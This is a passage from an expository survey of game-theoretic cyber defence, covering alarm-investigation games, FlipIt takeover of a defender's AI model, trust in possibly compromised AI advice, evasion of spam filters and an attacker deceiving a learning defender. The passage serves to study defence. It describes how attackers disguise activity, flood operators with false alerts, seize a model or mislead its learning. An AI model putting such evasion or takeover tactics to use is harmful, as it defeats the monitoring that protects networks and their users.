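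If such a tool cuts the cost of an investigation from 1 to 0.1, attacks against the strong detector fall from 0.6% of events to 0.06%. The defender still investigates 56% of alarms, but only 1% of alarms are real. Cheaper investigation should therefore reduce the share of alarms that are real, at least where attackers respond to it.

The investigation also has to be reliable. In the 2002 version, it recognises an attack only some of the time, and the product of this rate and the detection rate D has to pass the threshold. If investigators working with an AI assistant recognise 55% of the attacks they look at, they catch at most 49.5% of attackers with a 90% detector, just short of the 50% needed.

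Defenders can also adjust a detector's sensitivity. Higher sensitivity catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu model this trade-off with the curve D = F^r, where D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and a smaller r means a better detector. If r is 0.25, the false-alarm rate is 66% when the detector catches 90% of attacks, 24% when it catches 70%, and 6% when it catches 50%. The resulting costs per 10,000 events are about 7,500, 3,700 and 1,400. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu prove that the best setting is exactly at the threshold, because any extra sensitivity adds false alarms and isn't needed for deterrence.

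The cost jumps from 1,400 at the optimal detection rate of 50% back to 10,000 at 49%. It also jumps to 10,000 at a 50% rate if the attacker's gain turns out to be 55% of its penalty instead of 50%. Setting the detector at 60% costs about 1,000 more than the optimum but protects against errors of this size, which seems worthwhile when nobody knows the attacker's payoffs precisely.

Ordinary decision theory instead takes the attack rate as given and picks the setting with the lowest expected loss. If attacks make up 10% of events, the defender chooses a detection rate of 63% on the same curve, and attacks then fall to 2.7%. If the defender measures the new rate and optimises again, it lowers the detection rate to 40%, which is below the threshold, and attacks rise to 15%.

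Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that decision theory often makes a detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and that firms usually have lower costs when they use game theory instead. They acknowledge that game theory requires the attackers' payoffs, which are hard to estimate, while decision theory requires only an attack rate, which is easier to estimate. They later published the comparison again in a decision-analysis journal, which prompted a reply. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* argues that decision analysis can handle many strategic settings just as well, and proves the two approaches equivalent for some of them. Even so, a defender who treats last month's attack rate as fixed can still choose the wrong settings, because that rate was partly a response to last month's settings.

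### Trusting alarms too much or too little

Suppose that would-be attackers account for a fifth of all events, so attacks can't exceed 20%. The defender has the strong detector but departs from equilibrium by investigating only 40% of alarms, perhaps because the analysts are tired of false ones. It now catches 36% of attackers, and every would-be attacker attacks. The cost rises from 613 to about 13,700 per 10,000 events, which is worse than having no detector and playing the equilibrium. A sign of this under-trust is that the alarms become much more accurate, with 82% of them real. A team that noticed would investigate more of them, so under-trust can last only if something prevents that, such as a shortage of staff.

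Investigating too many alarms does much less harm. A defender who investigates all of them would catch 90% of attackers, so nobody attacks. Investigating the 500 false alarms costs 500, which is less than the equilibrium cost of 613. Committing to investigate a random 60% of alarms would still deter every attacker and would cost only 300. This is the Stackelberg advantage from the two-server game, and it has the same weakness: every alarm is now false, so each investigation looks pointless to the analyst. Software that opens a case on a fixed share of alarms might keep to this policy better than an analyst would. Attackers who don't care about the penalty would still attack, and the defender would need its investigations to catch them.

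Trusting the detector's silence too much is more dangerous. Suppose a defender with the weak detector investigates every alarm and treats events that raise no alarm as safe. The defender catches 40% of attackers, every would-be attacker attacks, and the cost is 13,200, compared with 10,000 in equilibrium.

Analysts may also demand too much certainty before they act. Many AI detectors attach a confidence score to each alarm. If a defender acts only on alarms that are at least 70% likely to be real, attacks rise to 11% of events, the rate at which alarms meet that standard. The cost is then about 6,600, more than ten times the equilibrium cost.

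Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested a similar rule on a public set of network records. They compared acting on scores of at least 50%, at least 70%, and at least a threshold based on the costs of the two kinds of error. When a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. This is slightly below the game's 10% because they count the cost of an investigation only when the alarm is false. The policy with the 9% threshold also corrected the scores to match how often attacks actually occurred. The 70% rule missed significantly more attacks, and the cost-based rule reduced the weighted loss by orders of magnitude. The experiment was a simulation in which fixed rules stood in for analysts and the attacks did not respond to the defender's rule. The game predicts that the 70% rule would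 do worse still against attackers who adapt.

### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can also raise the false-alarm rate. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes an intruder in an industrial plant who keeps trying to log into a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a reactor. The operators get so many alerts about the failed logins that they miss the one from the temperature sensor. Such feints are easier to produce than real attacks. Researchers have built tools that trigger false alarms by imitating the patterns a detector looks for, and have shown that these tools work on Snort, the detector in Hammar and Stadler's experiments.

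In the alarm game, suppose feints raise the strong detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Investigating an alarm now breaks even when 2.4% of events are attacks, so attackers can attack four times as often as before without making investigation worthwhile. Alarms per 10,000 events rise from about 550 to 2,170, and the defender has to investigate 1,205 of them instead of 307 to deter attackers. If it has only enough staff for 307, it investigates 14% of alarms and catches 13% of attackers, which is too few to deter them.

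The basic game assumes the defender has enough staff to investigate every alert, but real teams don't. The enterprises in the Ponemon survey investigate 37% of their alerts. If they chose at random, they would catch only about a third of attackers, even with a detector that flags 90% of them. Teams try to pick the most serious alerts, so they presumably do better than that, but an attacker's feints will then be most useful if they look serious too.

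An attacker who floods operators with false alerts lowers their trust in real ones without tampering with the detector. Ge and Zhu (2024), in *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems*, use this kind of attack to argue that models should treat trust as something the players shape. Most existing models treat it as a fixed or random input to estimate. If the attacker controls the detector itself, the defender also has reason to doubt the absence of an alert.

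Huang and Zhu propose software that makes some alerts less prominent, based on their category, so that operators can finish investigating the others. In their simulations, it cut the risk by up to 20%. The attacker also faces a dilemma, because the most destructive campaigns cost it more than it can bear.

### When attackers misjudge the detector

The models so far assume that the attacker knows D and F. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu let outside attackers be unsure of the detection rate D. The results stay the same as long as the attackers' beliefs are right on average, because an attacker's expected penalty is proportional to D and so depends only on the average of its beliefs.

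If attackers' beliefs about the detector are wrong on average, the defender can gain or lose. Suppose the company installs the strong detector in secret and attackers continue to attack in 10% of events. The company investigates every alarm and pays 2,350 per 10,000 events, down from 10,000. But it would pay only 613 if attackers knew about the detector, because a secret detector deters no one.

A company with the weak detector has the opposite interest, because it pays about 1,400 instead of 10,000 if attackers believe that the detector catches 90% of attacks. This bluff is fragile because attackers then expect the defender to catch half of them, but it catches only 22%. They will notice the difference if they keep count or share their results.

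A defender can keep its current detector settings secret without hiding how good its detection is overall. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), the defender draws a detector configuration at random before each interaction, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not which configuration was drawn. If the attacker could see the draw before moving, randomising would do no better than the best fixed configuration. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* also considers an attacker who knows nothing about where the detectors are and treats every possible placement as equally likely. The defender can then choose the placement that best blocks the route such an attacker will plan. However, an attacker who probes the network first will learn something about where the detectors are.

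### How good advice can hurt the defender

All the detectors so far have made mistakes. It would be natural to expect that an AI which is always right, shares the defender's goals and speaks only to the defender could do no harm. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove that it can. In their example the world is in one of two equally likely states, A or B. The defender may guess which one or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. The defender's payoff comes first:

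| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

The paper leaves the moves abstract. In a security setting, the state could be which of two servers an intruder is hiding on, and guessing a server could mean taking it offline. L could be a fast, noisy attack and R a slow, quiet one.

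Without the AI, the defender declines to guess because the risk of losing 10 on a wrong guess is too high. The attacker's best reply is R, and the defender gets 3. An AI that knows the state could tell the defender privately. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess is better for the defender than declining, so the AI will always reveal the state and the defender will always use the information. The attacker knows this and switches to L, which gives it 1 against a correct guess, while R gives it nothing. The defender ends up with 2 instead of 3.

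The AI's information raises the defender's payoff by 1 whichever move the attacker makes. The attacker's switch from R to L lowers that payoff by 2. The defender would like to promise to ignore the AI, but the promise isn't believable, because once the AI knows the state, both it and the defender gain from using the information.

In zero-sum games, private information cannot hurt in this way. Mattsson and colleagues give a case where it helps. A treasure lies in one of two places, and two players each search one. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and if both find it they share it equally. With no information, each player gets 1/2 on average. If an AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always finds it and shares it half the time, for an average of 3/4. If the AI's advice is public, both players go to the right place and the defender again gets 1/2 on average.

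A player can always ignore extra information, so having it never lowers the payoff the player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent. In a zero-sum game, this guaranteed payoff is also the equilibrium payoff, so extra information cannot lower that either. The guessing game is not zero-sum, and there the AI raises the defender's guarantee from 1 to 2 but lowers its equilibrium payoff from 3 to 2. Without the AI, the defender gets more than its guarantee because the attacker is not trying to hurt it as much as possible. The AI removes the attacker's reason for choosing the milder move.

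The alarm game is not zero-sum either. Investigations cost the defender money without helping the attacker, and penalties hurt the attacker without benefiting the defender. The weak detector that raised the defender's cost from 12,500 to 13,700 is an example of the same effect, and the defender there would gain by visibly switching it off. The guessing game is a constructed example, so it proves that good advice can backfire but not how often. In the alarm game, the defender can at least check whether the detector passes the threshold.

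Public information can do more damage. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's type prefers a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If an AI can publish verifiable proof of the type, it does so when the defender is strong, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. Attackers therefore take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff is then −3.5, down from 2. A company could end up in this position if its AI continually tests its defences and publishes the good results.

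The defender would avoid the loss in both examples if it could commit the AI in advance to revealing nothing. A commitment can also allow some disclosure. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies states that want to deter an attack and will later learn how willing they are to fight. It shows that a state gains by fixing beforehand, through a law or an automated system, which burdensome and visible action it will take in each case. The state can then use the least burdensome action that an adversary will notice, because the action no longer has to be burdensome enough to discourage bluffing. The model concerns war between states, and nobody has applied it to computer networks. The closest equivalent would be a company that decides what its AI will disclose before seeing the results of its own security tests.

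## What if the attacker may have taken over the AI model?

The alarm game assumes that the attacker cannot take over the detector. A defender who doubts this needs to know how likely it is that the attacker controls it. That depends on how hard both sides fight for control, which depends on how much the defender relies on the detector.

Game theorists have modelled this circle for cloud services, which run on remote computers and send data or commands to the devices that use them. Treating a defender's AI model as such a service is an interpretation, and it fits best when an intruder could seize the whole model, for instance by stealing an administrator's password. It fits less well when an attacker corrupts the model through its training data or inputs.

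### FlipIt, the game of stealthy takeover

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the fight for control as a game between two players, each with a button. Either player can press its button at any time to take control of a shared resource, such as a password or a server. Each press has a cost, and a player learns who had control only by pressing. Both want to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible at the lowest cost. The game grew out of attacks in which intruders stole all of a system's secrets and went unnoticed. RSA, the security company where three of the four authors worked, had itself suffered a serious breach.

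The defender's press could mean reinstalling the AI model from a trusted copy and changing the passwords that protect it, while the attacker's press is another break-in.

Suppose both players move at regular intervals, each with a random starting time. The defender makes f_D moves per month and the attacker makes f_A. The defender's cost-to-value ratio, c_D, is the cost of one move divided by the value to the defender of a month of control, and c_A is the same ratio for the attacker.

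Take the case where the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. The defender's moves divide time into intervals of 1/f_D months, and the attacker moves in a share f_A/f_D of them. Its moves fall at random points, so it holds the resource for half of such an interval on average. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

p = f_A / (2f_D)

If each player counts a month of control as 1, their monthly payoffs are

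defender: 1 − f_A/(2f_D) − c_D f_D

attacker: f_A/(2f_D) − c_A f_A

An extra attack per month gains the attacker 1/(2f_D) and costs it c_A. If the defender moves so often that the gain is smaller than the cost, the attacker gives up. If the gain is larger, the attacker speeds up until it moves at least as often as the defender. It is content with a slower pace only when the two are equal, which means that f_D = 1/(2c_A). The defender speeds up until another move gains no more than it costs, which happens when f_A/(2f_D²) = c_D. Together these conditions give f_A = c_D/(2c_A²) and

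p = c_D / (2c_A)

If c_D is 0.1 and c_A is 0.4, the defender reinstalls the model every 24 days and the attacker breaks in every 96 days. A break-in lasts 12 days on average, so the attacker holds the model 12.5% of the time. The formula applies when c_D is no higher than c_A. If c_A is lower, the attacker's share is 1 − c_A/(2c_D), which is more than half.

After subtracting the cost of its moves, the defender keeps 75% of the value of full control, while the attacker's gains only cover its costs. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the player with the higher cost per move always has a net gain of zero in this equilibrium. The defender could keep almost 87.5% of the value by committing to a slightly faster pace and visibly reinstalling the model a little more than 1.25 times a month, because no attack would then be profitable. This commitment is as hard to keep as the promise to investigate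 60% of alarms, and it requires low-cost moves. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise designing systems with low restoration costs, such as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an administrator can replace with a clean copy.

Reinstalling the model at regular intervals is a mistake if the attacker can tell when the defender last moved, because the attacker will break in straight after each reinstallation. With the ratios above, the attacker then controls the model almost all the time, and its moves cost half of what it gains. The defender can respond by moving at random, with the same chance of a move at every moment, which makes knowing the time of the last move useless. The attacker's best reply is then to go back to moving at regular intervals. Alternatively, the defender can move more than 2.5 times a month, so that no break-in lasts long enough to be worth its cost.

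### Training a defender to play FlipIt

The equilibrium assumes that both sides know each other's costs. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) instead trains AI defenders to cope with a range of attackers. The game lasts 100 steps. In each step, a player can do nothing, pay 1 to check who controls the resource, or pay 2 to take it. A player earns 1 for every step in control. The five attackers follow fixed rules. One moves every four steps, one moves in bursts, and one becomes more likely to move the longer it has waited. The other two check the resource periodically and retake it if they have lost it.

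The defender learned by trial and error over 200 rounds of 100 games each. After every round, the program tested it against all five attackers and made the harder ones more common in the next round. In the version that earned the most, the defender won a game if it controlled the resource for more than half the steps.

This general defender earned an average reward of 31.1 per game. A defender trained against the attackers in turn earned 23.2, and the best fixed rule earned 13.8. Specialists, each trained against a single attacker, averaged 40.0, which is roughly the most a general defender could earn. The general defender held the resource 76% of the time. Raising the threshold for winning to 70% of the steps increased this to 81% but cut the reward to 27.4. Against seven variants of the attackers that it had not faced in training, the general defender earned 32.3, compared with 14.2 for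 the one trained on attackers in turn. The general defender earned only 4.2 against the variant with longer bursts.

These rewards look high partly because the attackers never change their rules. In the original FlipIt equilibrium, two players with equal costs both earn zero reward. Cadet and colleagues also trained a defender against earlier versions of itself, with the cost of a check cut to 0.1. This led to a stalemate in which both players kept checking and retook the resource whenever they lost it. A low checking cost therefore matters a great deal, but it also helps the attacker if the attacker's checking cost is low too. The experiments covered only one resource and equal costs for both sides, and they leave open whether the training converges to an equilibrium. The defender never has to decide whether to rely on the resource it is fighting for.

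### How trust and control depend on each other

*Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) adds the decision whether to trust a system that an attacker may control. An administrator and an attacker compete for control of a cloud service in the game FlipIt, and whoever holds the service sends commands to a device, such as a self-driving car. The car does not know who sent a command, and can either obey it or rely on its own simpler controls. If the service is a defender's AI model, the model's advice corresponds to the commands, and the analyst who reads it corresponds to the car.

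The share of time p under attacker control is the device's prior distrust, the probability that any given command comes from the attacker. The device's response then sets the value of control, because a service that nobody obeys is worth less to hold. Write T^F(v_D, v_A) for the value of p that FlipIt produces when control is worth v_D to the administrator and v_A to the attacker. Write T^S(p) for the pairs of values that can arise when the device responds as well as it can to distrust p. A *Gestalt equilibrium* is a distrust p† and a pair of values that satisfy both conditions at once:

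(v_D†, v_A†) ∈ T^S(p†) and p† = T^F(v_D†, v_A†)

Takeovers are secret, so neither game comes first, and the solution has to be a point where the two agree.

Suppose an analyst gains 1 by following good advice and loses 4 by following advice from the attacker. If p is the analyst's distrust, the average gain from following advice is (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p, which Pawlick and colleagues call the *trust benefit*. It is positive only if distrust is below 20%. With cost-to-value ratios of 0.1 and 0.4, distrust is 12.5%, so the analyst follows all the advice and gains 0.375 from each piece on average. Those ratios assume that control has its full value, which is true when the analyst follows all the advice. The two games therefore agree, so this is a Gestalt equilibrium.

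The analyst's distrust stays at the prior because an attacker who knows what genuine advice looks like will imitate it. In *Flip the Cloud*, a command is either high-risk or low-risk. The car treats a command as high-risk if it differs by more than a set amount from what its own controls would do. An analyst could apply the same test to advice that departs from standard procedure. Pawlick and colleagues assume that the device benefits from obeying the administrator's low-risk commands and is harmed by obeying the attacker's high-risk ones. They also assume that both senders want the device to obey them, and that the attacker would rather it obey a high-risk command than a low-risk one.

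Each kind of command has its own trust benefit, TB_L for low-risk and TB_H for high-risk. It equals p times the gain from obeying the attacker's command plus (1 − p) times the gain from obeying the administrator's. When both senders use the same kind of command, four outcomes are possible:

| Both send | Device | Trust benefit | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | obeys | TB_L ≥ 0 | It would ignore a high-risk command |
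| Low-risk | ignores | TB_L < 0 | It would also ignore a high-risk command, and neither sender would rather send one |
| High-risk | obeys | TB_H ≥ 0 | The administrator also prefers high-risk commands, or the device would ignore a low-risk one |
| High-risk | ignores | TB_H < 0 | It would also ignore a low-risk command, and neither sender would rather send one |

In the only equilibrium where the two senders behave differently, the administrator sends high-risk commands and the attacker sends low-risk ones. The device ignores both, so this equilibrium exists only if obeying either would not help the device.

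Pawlick and colleagues fully solve the game for one set of payoffs, in which even the attacker's low-risk commands benefit the device somewhat. When the device's distrust is low, both senders use high-risk commands and the device obeys them. Above a threshold, it stops obeying high-risk commands, so both senders switch to low-risk ones, which it still obeys. In this case, distrust limits the harm the attacker can do, and the service keeps running.

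### Following only some of the advice

Now suppose break-ins become cheaper and the attacker's ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the analysts keep following all the advice, distrust rises to 0.1/(2 × 0.2) = 25%, and following the advice loses money on average.

The outcome depends on what ignored advice does to each side's stake. Suppose first that the attacker wants only to mislead the analysts, while the defender would protect the model anyway because of the confidential data it holds. If the analysts follow a share s of the advice, control is worth s times as much to the attacker, so its ratio rises to 0.2/s and distrust becomes 25% × s. At s = 80%, distrust is back at 20%. The analysts are then indifferent between following advice and ignoring it, so following 80% of it is a best response. If break-ins become cheaper still, distrust stays at 20% and the analysts follow less:

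| Attacker's ratio | Distrust if analysts follow everything | Share of advice followed in equilibrium | Distrust in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 20% | 20% |

Much as in the alarm game, the analysts' payoffs determine the probability they assign to the attacker controlling the model, and the attacker's costs determine how often they follow its advice. When that probability is 20%, the advice gains them nothing on average, however often they follow it. The defender would do better to commit to reinstalling the model slightly more than 2.5 times a month, which is enough to make the attacker give up. Reinstallation then costs about 25% of the value of control instead of 20%, but the analysts can follow all of the model's advice.

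If the attacker also wants the data, partial trust has less effect. When half of the attacker's stake doesn't depend on the AI's advice, the analysts must cut the share of advice they follow to 60% to bring distrust down to 20%. When more than 80% of the stake doesn't depend on the advice, distrust stays above 20% even if they ignore all of it.

Even partial trust gives no Gestalt equilibrium when both sides' stakes shrink in proportion to it. If the analysts follow half of the advice, both ratios double and distrust is still 25%. At that level, following any advice loses money, so the analysts stop following it. Control of the model is then worth nothing to either side, so the attacker leaves. The advice is sound again and the analysts should follow all of it, which brings the attacker back. No level of trust is therefore consistent with the distrust it produces.

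### Does an equilibrium always exist?

*Flip the Cloud* leaves this question to future work. *iSTRICT* (Pawlick, Chen and Zhu, 2018) addresses it for a device that uses several cloud services. A separate FlipIt game determines who controls each service, and the device then chooses which services to trust in a single signalling game. The device's payoffs depend on how well it steers or regulates itself with the data it accepts. *iSTRICT* does not use reputation scores because devices may deal with a service only once and attackers can fake feedback.

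Pawlick and colleagues state a theorem that at least one Gestalt equilibrium exists under five assumptions about the payoffs. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a solution if the responses have no gaps. At exactly the threshold, the device is willing to follow any share of the commands, which is meant to fill the gap between following all of them and following none. They also conclude that the device never ignores a service completely, because nobody would then attack that service and ignoring it would be a mistake. The threshold therefore limits how much the device distrusts a service, whatever the costs of attack and defence, just as 20% does in the table above.

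The existence proof seems to have a gap. It requires partial trust to lower the attacker's stake relative to the defender's, but one of the five assumptions is that both sides gain nothing when the device ignores them, so both stakes shrink in the same proportion. The example without an equilibrium appears to satisfy all five assumptions, which would make it a counterexample. The proof works when the attacker's stake shrinks faster than the defender's and reaches zero, as in the table. Pawlick and colleagues simulated two self-driving vehicles and found that strategic trust performed better than naive policies, but this result doesn't fill the gap in the proof.

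### Zero trust and the value of checking

A *zero-trust* system checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside the network. *Zero-Trust Cyber Resilience* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models this as a game, with a trust score defined as the probability that a user, device or service is not hostile. For a cloud service, the score starts at 1 − p from FlipIt and is updated by Bayes' rule with each new piece of evidence. Because checking everything constantly slows a network down, the paper replaces the usual slogan, "never trust, always verify", with "Never trust, verify (defense) strategically".

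Checking can also restore an equilibrium when both stakes depend on use. Suppose the analysts test each piece of advice, perhaps by repeating part of the investigation, and act only on advice that passes. Genuine advice passes 95% of the time and the attacker's passes 60%. Control is then worth 95% of its former value to the defender and 60% to the attacker. Their ratios rise from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.105 and 0.333, so distrust falls from 25% to 15.8%. Advice that passes is genuine 89% of the time, which is enough to act on, while advice that fails is genuine only 40% of the time. The analysts' rule is therefore right given the distrust it produces, which makes this an equilibrium. The test works because it reduces the attacker's stake more than the defender's, and it would stop working if the attacker learned to write advice that passes as often as genuine advice.

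Ge and Zhu describe GAZETA, a system that models a user moving through a 5G network with stored passwords. At each step, the defender chooses whether to demand further proof of identity. An attacker who takes too many steps to reach its target loses its foothold. In experiments, legitimate users got through faster and attackers took longer than under other access rules. The defender also corrected its initial trust in a user when that trust was mistaken. These results concern people and devices logging in. Ge and Zhu offer the wider framework as a design method and do not prove that it makes networks safer.

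### Trust in AI and its adoption

In their later work on AI, Ge and Zhu argue that trust and the adoption of AI reinforce each other. AI improves a network's judgement of whom to trust, and its success makes people more willing to use it. They call this a "meta-game" with a good equilibrium, in which trust and AI use grow together, and a bad one, in which distrust keeps people from seeing AI's value. They describe both equilibria only in words, without specifying payoffs or proving that either exists. Their formal work on trust consists of definitions of the trust score and its Bayesian revision, and standard equilibrium conditions.

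The FlipIt example, with ratios of 0.1 for the defender and 0.4 for the attacker, gives a version with payoffs. Suppose the attacker wants only the confidential data that the model reads, so its stake doesn't depend on the advice, while the defender values the model only as far as the analysts use it. If the analysts follow all the advice, distrust is 12.5% and they are right to follow it. If they follow half, the defender's ratio doubles, the model gets less protection and distrust rises to 25%, so they should follow less. If they follow none, the defender stops maintaining the model, and the attacker breaks in once and keeps it, which justifies complete distrust.

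Following all of the model's advice and following none of it are both equilibria, with the same software and attacker. The tipping point is at 62.5% of the advice, where distrust is exactly 20%. The claim in *iSTRICT* that a device never ignores a service completely doesn't apply here, because this attacker still gains from a model that nobody uses.

To avoid the bad equilibrium, Ge and Zhu recommend governance that makes AI transparent and accountable, with liability rules and insurance for its errors. The example suggests a more specific measure, maintaining the model no matter how few people use it. If the defender had to reinstall it every 23 days, a break-in would last 11.5 days on average, but the attacker would need 12 days of control to break even. Attacks would no longer be worthwhile, and the analysts could safely start using the model again.

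## How can an attacker exploit a defence that learns?

Unlike the attacker in FlipIt, an attacker can turn the defender's AI to its advantage without taking over the whole model. Detectors learn partly from data that attackers produce. An attacker can disguise its activity to evade a detector, behave in ways that mislead the defender as it learns, or plant material in the data that a model trains on or reads.

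### Disguise and retraining

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter's owner and a spammer. The filter gives each word a score, the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate email, and blocks a message if its total score passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than the gain from getting through. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 each, and gains 20 for each message that gets through.

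An owner who expects this can correct for it. For each incoming message x′, the corrected filter works out which original spam messages x the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

An innocent-looking message therefore counts as likely spam if many common spam messages would look like that after disguise. Dalvi and colleagues tried both filters on a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones:

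| Spammer | Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends spam unchanged | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| Adds words | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| Adds words | Corrected | 93 | 0 |

The corrected filter blocked no legitimate messages because this spammer rarely sends a message that still looks like ordinary spam. It did worse when the spammer could replace words with synonyms, missing 164 spam messages, though the ordinary filter missed 408.

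These results assume that the owner knows the spammer's costs and that the spammer still expects the ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, play never reached an equilibrium, and the owner's payoff alternated between two values. Words the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as innocent again.

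In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that no real attacker knows the filter perfectly, but showed that an attacker may not need to. They gave efficient methods for learning enough about a simple filter to get past it.

### When it helps to commit first

An attacker who can test a detector before attacking is responding to a choice the defender has already made. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this order of moves. The defender first chooses the filter's weights w. The attacker sees them and changes its messages, with a penalty that grows with the square of the change. The defender therefore has to solve a *bilevel* problem, which means minimising its own loss given that the attacker will respond as well as it can.

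In a simple case of the model, the attacker gains a fixed amount for every point it takes off a message's score. Its best reply lowers the score from w·x to w·x − k‖w‖², where w is the filter's weights, x is the message's features, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and k is larger when messages are easier to change. The attacker can lower the score by 16k if the filter puts a weight of 4 on one feature, but by only 4k if it puts a weight of 1 on each of four features. A defender who expects evasion should therefore avoid relying on a few strong signals.

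Another example shows what commitment adds. Suppose a detector scores data transfers from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm above a cut-off. Attackers' transfers score 80. Each point that disguise takes off the score reduces the attacker's payoff by 1, and getting past the detector adds 20. Among harmless transfers, 1% score above 75 and 4% score above 59. A defender who trains on undisguised attacks sets the cut-off at 75, and attackers give up 5 to get through. If the defender retrains and lowers the cut-off to 70, they give up 10. At 59, they would have to give up 21, so they stop using disguise and the detector catches them all.

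The newest data contain no attack that scores below 80. A defender who retrains on them will move the cut-off back to 75. This removes three quarters of the false alarms, but the attacker and defender will then start adapting to each other again. The defender does better to commit to keeping the cut-off at 59, even though the data seem to support a higher one.

A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs and can randomise does at least as well by committing as in any Nash equilibrium. It can always announce its equilibrium strategy, and the attacker's equilibrium reply is then still a best reply. (This assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the reply that suits the defender, which a tiny change of strategy can usually bring about.)

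Committing can hurt the defender when either condition fails. If getting past the detector is worth 25 instead of 20, attackers spend the 21 needed to get past it, so every attack gets through and the defender still has four times the false alarms. Committing also hurts a defender that needs to be unpredictable but can't randomise. In the two-server game, a company that announces that its analyst will always watch the database loses 1 a night, more than it loses in equilibrium. A fixed detector that attackers can probe is similarly predictable, and *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) mentions later games in which the defender randomises its predictions instead.

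Brückner and Scheffer also give the conditions under which a defender can safely play a Nash equilibrium, as if both sides moved at once. There must be only one equilibrium, and the attacker must be rational, play its equilibrium strategy and know nothing about the model before it acts. An attacker who can probe the model breaks the last condition. The usual alternative is to assume that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, but Brückner and Scheffer consider this too pessimistic, since a fraudster wants profit rather than bad filtering. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) likewise gives the attacker aims that are not simply the opposite of the defender's.

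*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the Stackelberg version of the game assumes the defender knows the attacker's costs and options perfectly. In practice, a defender would have to learn them by watching the attacker.

### Learning from an impostor

A defender can learn an attacker's payoffs by trying out a series of strategies and seeing which target the attacker chooses each time. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, show how an attacker can abuse this. In their example, one guard protects two targets, which could equally be an analyst and two servers. The defender's payoff comes first:

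| | Attacker tries A | Attacker tries B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard protects A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard protects B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The defender values the targets equally, but the attacker gains 3 from A and only 1 from B. If the guard protects A with probability c, the attacker expects 3(1 − c) from A and c from B, which are equal when c is 3/4. The defender commits to this strategy, or protects A slightly less often, so that the attacker chooses A. The attacker gains 3/4 on average and the defender loses 1/4.

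Now suppose the attacker pretends that A is also worth only 1 to it. When the defender tries c = 0.6, an honest attacker would attack A and expect 1.2. The deceptive attacker instead attacks B, the less protected target, as an attacker who valued the targets equally would, and expects 0.6. The defender concludes that the targets are worth the same to the attacker and settles on c = 1/2. The attacker then attacks A every time. Its gain doubles to 3/2, and the defender's loss doubles to 1/2. The defender cannot detect the deception, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally could behave in the same way.

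The impostor has imitated an attacker whose gains are exactly the defender's losses, which makes the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the defender's best strategy is its *maximin* strategy, the one with the best worst case. The defender could have computed this strategy from its own payoffs alone, so it has learned nothing useful.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker able to imitate any type can do no better than to lead the defender to a maximin strategy. The defender can guarantee its maximin payoff, here −1/2, against every type, so it never accepts less. Whatever type the attacker imitates, the defender therefore protects the expected target at least half the time, and the attacker cannot gain more than 3/2. The attacker achieves this maximum by imitating the exactly opposed type. Imitating that type is one of the best lies whenever the maximin strategy leaves no target completely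 exposed or completely protected. It is also an easy lie to tell, because a defender has good reason to believe that an attacker wants to hurt it.

### Making the lie unprofitable

The defender can respond by committing to a *policy*, a rule that fixes in advance what it will do for each thing it might learn. In the example, suppose the defender protects A half the time and B 49% of the time if it learns that the targets are worth the same. An attacker who really valued them equally would now choose B. The impostor has to do the same to keep up the pretence, and gains 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it could get by being honest. When the attacker's interests really are opposed to the defender's, the policy lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.01.

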